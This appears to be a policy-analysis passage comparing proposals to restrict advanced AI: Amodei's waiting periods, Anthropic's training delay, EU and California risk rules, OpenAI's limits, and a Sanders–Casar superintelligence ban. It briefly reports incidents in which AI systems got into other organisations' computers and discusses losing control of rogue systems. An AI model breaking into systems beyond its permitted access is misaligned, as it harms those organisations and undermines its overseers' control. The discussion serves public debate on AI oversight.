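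The authorities would have two powers to stop a company, and the burden of proof would differ between them. They could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society. Unless the law said otherwise, the authorities would presumably have to support that finding. They could also block any model with a given ability that did not meet the safety standard for that ability, and the developer would be responsible for meeting the standard. If the law contained only the first power, a model would stay on the market whenever the evidence was inconclusive.

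Amodei also wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait. A company wouldn't have to prove anything for the wait to end, but the delay would give people time to find evidence. He would keep ordinary liability too, so a company that had followed all the rules could still have to pay for damage caused by its carelessness.

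Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause, so this delay, which resembles such a pause, is voluntary. Amodei argues that only a law can get every company to comply.

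### The reasons behind the rules

These rules rest on more than the argument that a superintelligence could have any goal. The EU's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. Logical possibility is therefore not enough, but the definition doesn't require a probability. California's law similarly concerns foreseeable and material risks. Both cover several dangers besides harmful goals, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they would still make sense if every system did exactly what its user asked.

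OpenAI's new requirements draw mainly on what it has observed, including the attack on Hugging Face. Its proposal to limit the intelligence of even an aligned system relies instead on a possibility argument, that something vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control". OpenAI could support this argument with evidence about how people's control of AI systems changes as the systems become more capable.

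The October 2025 statement lists concerns ranging from people losing their jobs and freedoms to potential human extinction, but gives no likelihood for any of them. Its signatories still need to give some reason to think the danger is realistic and that waiting would make people safer.

Sponsors and supporters of the American bill give several kinds of reason for it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office cited incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers. Casar says in a press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", whether the cause is a rogue system or the people who control it. One supporter, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking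 for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present course. The reports of the bill don't give his evidence for this very strong claim about likelihood.

The incidents are good evidence for making developers show more before they proceed. They are weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because developers' failure to control particular systems in 2026 doesn't show that nobody will ever be able to control a more capable one. What developers would have to show also depends on the definition of superintelligence. The press release covers a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk, citing a summary of the bill, says it covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the second wording,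 a developer might have to show that its system performs worse than people at many tasks.

Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, so the bill and the October 2025 statement differ less in practice than they seem to. Under either, superintelligence would remain illegal by default, and anyone who wanted to build it would have to persuade others to change the law, though only the statement specifies what developers would have to show.
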